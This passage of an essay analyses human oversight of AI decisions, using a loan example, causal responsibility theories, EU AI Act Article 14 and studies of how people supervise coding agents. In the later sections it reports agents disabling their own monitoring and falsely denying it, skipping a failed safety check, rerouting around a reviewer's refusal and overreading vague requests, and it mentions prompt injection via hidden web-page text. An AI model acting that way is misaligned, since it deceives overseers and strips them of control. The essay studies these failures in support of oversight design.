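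Reasons also range from immediate concerns to long-term plans. In an example that Baum and colleagues take from Giulio Mecacci, a self-driving car brakes and merges perfectly but doesn't follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A lender's system might likewise respond correctly to each missed payment but fail to reflect the lender's commitment to serve people with irregular incomes.

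It is also hard to say how much tracking is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts their theory to scientific research, finds it unclear whether their notion of control is all-or-nothing. Researchers have begun trying to measure this control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines records of how drivers and partly automated cars behave with questionnaires about how much control the drivers felt. Both kinds of evidence are useful because a reviewer can feel in control even when her input has no effect.

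### Causing and knowing

Beckers's theory is narrower and more exact. A person is responsible for an outcome if she meets a causal condition and an epistemic one, which concerns what she believed. For the causal condition, he uses his own version of the NESS test. She meets the epistemic condition if, by her own estimate, some other available act would have done one of two things:

- made the outcome less likely
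- left it equally likely, but made her less likely to be its cause

The chance that an outcome occurs matters more than the chance that a person causes it. In Beckers's example, an assassin turns on a switch, which raises the chance that a bomb explodes from 0.6 to 1. This also lowers the chance that he will cause the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4, but that does not excuse him.

The second covers people who think the outcome is certain. Each member of a firing squad may believe that the others will kill the prisoner anyway. If only the chance of death mattered, none of them would be responsible. Likewise, a reviewer may know that her manager reverses every rejection. The refusal is then certain whatever she does, but in the equations above she causes it only if she approves it. If she approves a refusal that she knows is wrong, she is responsible for it, so she should still reject the refusal.

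The two conditions are easier to meet than they may seem. In a gate, the coin-tosser and the rubber-stamper both know that approving a refusal makes it more likely than rejecting it would, and their approval causes it. Both are therefore responsible for every refusal they approve, although neither knows whether any of them is right. Beckers defines responsibility for AI systems and assumes that a system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly. A human reviewer can be exhausted or manipulated, so applying that assumption to her leaves out most of what Fischer and Ravizza were trying to explain. Beckers also sets aside blame and the responsibility that comes with a role, such as a captain's for everything that happens on the ship.

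### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this it derives four conditions a person must meet to reduce a risk reliably: they must have some action available that would avert it (causal power), know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

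The table applies them to five reviewers at a gate.

| Reviewer | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each file | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reads carefully, but her manager reverses every rejection | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Has thirty seconds and a score she can't interpret | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Is too tired to concentrate | yes | perhaps | no | yes |
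| Understands the file but wants certain groups refused | yes | yes | yes | no |

The reviewer in the second row has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to influence the result. If overriding the system would cost a reviewer her bonus, that option is merely unattractive. She still has the power to override the system, though the threat may affect her intentions.

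Nadia, who follows the score although she could read the file, is harder to classify. People who work with a reliable system for a long time can develop "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues think might count as a failure of self-control or of intentions.

Sterz and colleagues sum up their view by saying that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This is false on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, because the reviewer in the second row is responsible for her approvals and means well, but protects nobody. Sterz and colleagues avoid the problem by making causal power part of their definition of responsibility. They say they mean self-control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but they define it as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which Jones lacks while Black is watching.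 Their stronger definition is better for oversight, because an applicant needs a reviewer who can stop a wrong refusal.

All four conditions depend on the employer as well as the reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The paper argues that overseers need motivating work to keep fitting intentions, so a lender can't secure those intentions just by hiring conscientious people.

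### From conditions to results

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, builds on these conditions but judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer might meet all four conditions and still prevent little harm because the system's errors can't be detected from the files she sees.

The framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring depends on whether the overseer has the right information, can notice the important signs in it, and interprets them correctly. Intervention depends on whether she is able and willing to act, and whether a suitable action with acceptable downsides is available at that moment. Causal power is only part of intervention.

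It also sets three increasingly demanding goals for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. A reviewer who catches a few errors but reverses many correct recommendations might achieve the second goal and miss the third.

Some overseers don't have to look at individual decisions. The framework also includes people who watch for patterns and have the system retrained, and people who enforce laws and contracts.

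The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. These trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they didn't measure whether it reduced harm. The paper leaves open how to test oversight against legal requirements and when it is reasonable to give a person the job. It also describes a dilemma in which people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

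### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of these conditions law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Most systems for assessing creditworthiness count as high-risk. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

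The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues match the items to their own conditions:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it (epistemic access)
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (epistemic access and self-control)
- interpret its output correctly (epistemic access)
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation (causal power and self-control)
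- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar (causal power and self-control)

The fourth item should rule out the manager who reverses every rejection. Frankfurt may be right that the reviewer is responsible even if she can't change the result, but the Act is meant to reduce risks, and she can't reduce them without the power to change the result.

The list does less to rule out the coin-tosser, because a provider could enable her to do all five things and she could still toss her coin. Another article requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but she could have those too. Sterz and colleagues find little in the text that corresponds to fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give companies a reason to care about their overseers' intentions. A court could still hold that a system isn't "effectively" overseen if its reviewers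 ignore the files. The article containing the list doesn't define "effectively", and following the official technical standards will create only a presumption that a company has complied.

Sterz and colleagues also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. If the system has misread an applicant's salary, a reviewer may interpret the score correctly and still miss the mistake.

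The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

This is a gate with two keys, D = S × H₁ × H₂, where S is now the match and D the action taken on it. Both confirmations pass the but-for test even if neither person looks at the pictures. The benefit of a second person depends on how carefully and independently the two check. If each would independently catch half of all false matches, together they would catch three quarters. If the second person trusts the first, they catch only half. If each looks less carefully because the other will check too, and so catches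 only 30%, together they catch 51%, barely more than one careful person would have caught alone. The word "separately" should at least stop the second person from copying the first, provided she can't see the first answer before giving her own.

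## What changes when the system is an AI agent that acts in many steps?

The lender's scoring system makes one recommendation, which is reviewed by one person. An AI agent takes many steps to complete a task, using tools such as search and email, and chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Suppose the lender gives an agent a loan application to process. The agent takes 200 steps and must ask an employee to approve ten of them, including buying a credit report, emailing the applicant and, at step 200, refusing the loan.

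The last approval is an ordinary gate, so the employee's click passes the but-for test. Some steps that nobody approved may pass it too. Suppose that at step 37 the agent records regular payments into the applicant's account as gifts when they are wages. Sorting payments isn't on the list of steps that need approval. The agent then puts his income at £14,000 instead of £26,000, and later steps rely on that figure.

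At step 200 the agent shows the employee a summary that supports refusal. Let E be 1 if the evidence on her screen supports refusal. If she reads all of it and acts on it, her equation is H = S × E. The careful reviewer's equation was H = S × F, where F was 1 if the applicant's whole file supported refusal. Here the summary supports refusal but the whole file does not, so E is 1 and F is 0, and she approves a wrong refusal, as a rubber-stamper would have.

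The lender could show her the bank statements as well, but if she has to recheck every step, the agent saves her little work. The lender could also require approval at step 37, but only if it knew beforehand that this step would matter.

The agent's account of its own work may also be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring tool from a program and then told the user that it hadn't.

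Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to deal with this problem when it built an automatic approver for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approver reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. In tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the approver worse at judging when the agent had overstepped. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the approver can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

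### A refusal that changes only the route

Suppose that at step 60 the agent asks to buy a credit report from a company whose data the employee distrusts. She says no, but the agent then gets the same data through another service, which needs no approval, and adds it to the file.

Let H be 1 if she approves the purchase, C be 1 if the agent gets the data by the other route, and Q be 1 if the data ends up in the file:

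- C = 1 − H
- Q = max(H, C)

Q is 1 whatever she decides. This is like the case of the reviewer whose colleague is waiting to refuse the same loan, except that here the agent itself provides the backup. If she approves the purchase, her approval preempts the second route. If she refuses, Lewis's chains and the NESS test imply that her refusal helped to cause the purchase she was trying to prevent.

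The lender knows about a human colleague because it gave him the job. But an agent may discover its second route only after the reviewer refuses, so nobody could have put that route into a causal model beforehand. Someone who checks the approval process in advance will see a gate at step 60 and wrongly conclude that the data can't get in without the reviewer's approval.

But the user often wants the agent to find another route. A free source solves the problem if the employee said no because the report was too expensive, but it defeats her purpose if she said no because the data was unreliable. The agent can't tell from a bare "no" which reason she had.

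Claude Code is designed to look for another route when its automatic approver blocks an action. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. But agents sometimes try to get around obstacles anyway. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the automatic approver stopped another agent from publishing a report on a public website after the agent couldn't upload it to an internal drive.

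Each new route also gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the agent has to ask about every route, and she catches 90% of bad requests. If it tries three routes to the same bad result, she stops all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so the result gets through 27% of the time. This assumes her mistakes are independent, but she might become more suspicious after the first request or give in by the third. Anthropic limits the problem for its automatic approver by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

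### Which questions to a person are real?

A person who is asked ten times may have fewer than ten chances to change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement by what the person's answers can change. It uses an idea from computing theory called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person.

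They call a question a *real query* if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. A question isn't real if the machine ignores the answer, or if every answer leads by some path to the same output. The question the employee answers "no" to at step 60 isn't real for the second reason, if we treat the data in the file as the output. Stopping the machine doesn't count as an output.

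This gives three types of set-up:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only let it continue or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is its output.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, that is trivial monitoring. If it offers several and the driver picks one, that is endpoint action. If the driver and the planner work out the departure time, stops and roads together, that is involved interaction.

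The lender's gate counts as trivial monitoring if the reviewer's "no" only leaves the application waiting, and as endpoint action if she chooses between a refusal and a loan. Baum and Laux would consider her in the loop in both cases, because they ask whether the process can run without her, not whether she can steer it. Even if an agent needs ten approvals, the review is still trivial monitoring if each "no" only stops the agent.

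The definition can miss questions that matter, though. Suppose the agent does ask about the payments at step 37, and an employee wrongly tells it to count them as gifts. At step 200 a second employee, who is free to grant or refuse the loan, refuses it. Both outcomes were possible whatever the first employee said, so the agent's question was not a real query. But if she had said "wages", the second employee would have seen a higher income and granted the loan, so her answer is a but-for cause of the refusal. The classification describes what a set-up makes possible, so it can't replace examining what happened in a particular case.

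Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the most potential to be safe and reliable, because each real query shows the person something about what the machine is doing and so breaks one opaque process into several smaller ones. They also find that it unavoidably becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result as people and machines take more turns.

It is also hard to prove which type a system belongs to, because a company could build one that asks many questions and then ignores the answers, or even acts against them.

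### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so much of the evidence about supervision comes from them. Anthropic collected most of the figures below about its own products.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

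Experienced users in effect let the agent act unless they interrupt it, rather than approving each action first. Anthropic interprets their extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but most interruptions were probably not attempts to prevent harm. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison also doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's habits, because people who like to approve every action may have stopped using the product.

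An interruption can stop only the steps the agent hasn't yet taken. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake. About one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, so a user who comes back at the end has missed most of the decisions.

People seem to be less involved when the task is harder. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Claude made these classifications, and it had no access to any review outside the conversation.

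When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always give it. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% when it first described the automatic approver and 97% in August 2026. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task.

Users could read every request and still approve 97% of them, since most of the commands are probably safe. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

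The automatic approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that it had allowed. If the lender's agent had this approver and a person also had to approve every action, the person would change the outcome in only six of 1,053 cases. That assumes the person would be as careful as the testers, who didn't know that anything else was checking the commands.

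The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe. The result covers only dangerous commands, but the automatic approver lets most ordinary actions through. In an earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 such actions by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic's other comparison is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to manual or automatic approval, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval.

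Even so, ten approvals among 200 steps look like poor protection. If the agent makes one harmful mistake, and it is equally likely to happen at any step, there is a 5% chance that the step needs approval. If the employee catches 13.6% of the harmful mistakes she reviews, she prevents about 0.7% of all such mistakes. Asking for approval at the riskiest steps would help, but she would still miss more than 86% of the mistakes unless she caught them more often than the testers did.

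The programmer Simon Willison, an outside commentator, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he also wants more independent evidence about the alternative, an automatic approver. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running a test. The command looks routine, and he doubts any version of the approver could stop it.

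These findings are consistent with Chiodo and colleagues, who expect fatigue and automation bias when a person can only say "continue" or "stop". Most permission requests offer only those two choices. Users can change a plan, which may be why they reject so many, although they probably reject some because of taste rather than because they found a mistake.

### What a broad request causes

In another example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on her own computer.

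Her request would have been a but-for cause of the deletion, because the agent would not have started work without it. For the same reason, it is a but-for cause of everything else the agent does in that session. If a web page contains hidden instructions that trick the agent into sending her passwords to a thief, her request is a but-for cause of the theft too. The but-for test doesn't distinguish what she asked for from what the agent added, and neither does Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1 in each case.

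Comparing her request with a clearer one is more helpful than comparing it with no request at all. If the agent would have left the server alone had she written "clean up the old branches on my computer", then it acted on the server because her request was vague.

That comparison doesn't always reveal a fault in the request. ABC News reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which agents considered whether to keep safety monitoring in place, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent took an instruction about a different part of its work as a reason to turn off security alerts. The user could have prevented this only by forbidding it, which few people would think to do. Robertson's procedure for negligence doesn't help here, because the user wasn't careless. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for what the agents did.

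The companies that build and deploy agents, by contrast, can learn from such incidents. A company that knows its agents sometimes read too much into instructions has reason to expect more such cases, so on Feinberg's view the agent's behaviour would hardly break the company's causal connection to the outcome.

Anthropic's automatic approver distinguishes the actions a request causes from the actions it authorises. It treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to make the fix.

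The rule is hard to apply. An earlier version of the approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The user might, for example, have approved something similar earlier. An approval at step 20 can therefore help cause an action at step 150 that the user never sees.

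The problem gets worse when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic checks the work when it is delegated, while the instructions can still be compared with what the user said.

### Limits set in advance

If people can't usefully approve each step an agent takes, they could decide beforehand what it may do. Baum and Laux call this *anticipatory* oversight. Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency before a person could react. People can still adjust how sensitive the braking system is. Baum and Laux think agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to correct individual decisions, but that limits set in advance could still work.

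Baum and Laux count a design choice as oversight only if a person sets limits for a system in operation, for the particular setting in which it works, and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. They classify a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design rather than oversight.

The ICO's draft guidance doesn't count design-stage choices as meaningful involvement in a decision. Baum and Laux similarly hold that a person who sets limits in advance can't become causally necessary for a particular output.

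But a limit can be a but-for cause in a particular case, as the credit team's cut-off score was. Suppose the lender bans its agent from using the distrusted company's data, and software blocks the agent when it tries to get that data at step 60. Without the ban, the data would have gone into this applicant's file.

Baum and Laux disagree with the ICO less than it seems, because they are asking different questions. Baum and Laux ask whether people can control an agent's risks, which a ban can help them do. The ICO asks whether a person considered the applicant, and a ban chosen in advance can't show that.

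A limit can also succeed where an approval fails. Let W be 1 if the ban is in force, so that Q = (1 − W) × max(H, C). When W = 1, Q is 0 whatever the values of H and C, so the ban blocks both routes, while the employee at step 60 could refuse only one. This works only if the software recognises the data wherever the agent finds it. Anthropic has added limits of this kind for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. Its approver is designed never to allow these actions, so a user who wants to take one has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself.

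Willison would go further and run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. This limit doesn't require software to judge what the agent is trying to do, but it rules out some useful work.

Many people set poor limits. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. According to Anthropic, nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed any command or had the same practical effect. Such a rule is a script that approves whatever the agent proposes (H = S), and the user is a but-for cause of every harmful command it lets through. The automatic mode now ignores these broad rules.

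The agent must also be unable to change its own limits, because a limit it can edit offers little protection. In OpenAI's two incidents, agents weakened the systems monitoring them. Anthropic's approver blocks the agent's attempts to change its own permissions or turn off logging.

### Rules and proposals for agents

The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026 and accepted responses until 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes the call document, which covers six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. The document explains how the ICO currently interprets data protection law for agents, but it is not binding. The evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

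Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) reports that the ICO asked about identifiers for individual agents and logs that reveal tampering. Both would help establish who did what. In the loan example, a reliable log would show that the agent recorded the wages as gifts at step 37 and that nobody approved this. But a log records only what happened. To find out whether the employee's "no" at step 60 could have kept the data out, the lender would have to rerun the agent from that step, probably several times, because an agent may take different steps each time.

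Companies also can't blame the agent, according to Richard Nevinson of the ICO, who said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of an earlier report on agents, gives suppliers much of the work of setting limits. The ICO considers members of the public unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent without help, particularly one that works very quickly. Suppliers should therefore set up good governance before they sell an agent and make sure it suits the customer's task.

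Existing rules on automated decisions are hard to apply to agents because it isn't obvious which of the 200 steps is the decision. The lender would point to step 200, where an employee approved the refusal. The applicant could point to step 37, the automatic finding about his income, and argue from the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment that if a credit score can be a decision, this finding might be one too. But that judgment wasn't about agents, and a court might see the finding as only preparation for the decision.

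*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. It also proposes controlling which tools an agent may use and which actions it may take at the moment it acts, as well as its access to data. The proposal includes a record that runs from the original data to the final effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

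Developers already decide much of this through their products' settings. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained them to do better and added a monitor that follows the whole task instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor could detect a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps, and it can pause the agent and alert the user.

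| Arrangement | What happens if the user does nothing? | The user's role |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | the agent waits | gate |
| No approvals, but the user can interrupt | the agent continues | veto window |
| Anthropic's automatic approver | the agent continues, but waits for her after repeated blocks | veto window, then gate |
| OpenAI's monitor | the agent continues unless the monitor pauses it | veto window, then gate |
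| Limits set in advance | the agent continues within the limits | sets the limits, but need not see the case |

In the third and fourth rows, an automatic system decides when the user becomes a gate. If the system misses a harmful action, it never asks her about that action. Since October 2026, Anthropic has been making its automatic approver the default for new sessions on several plans in most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes actions themselves, such as changes to systems that a business depends on.
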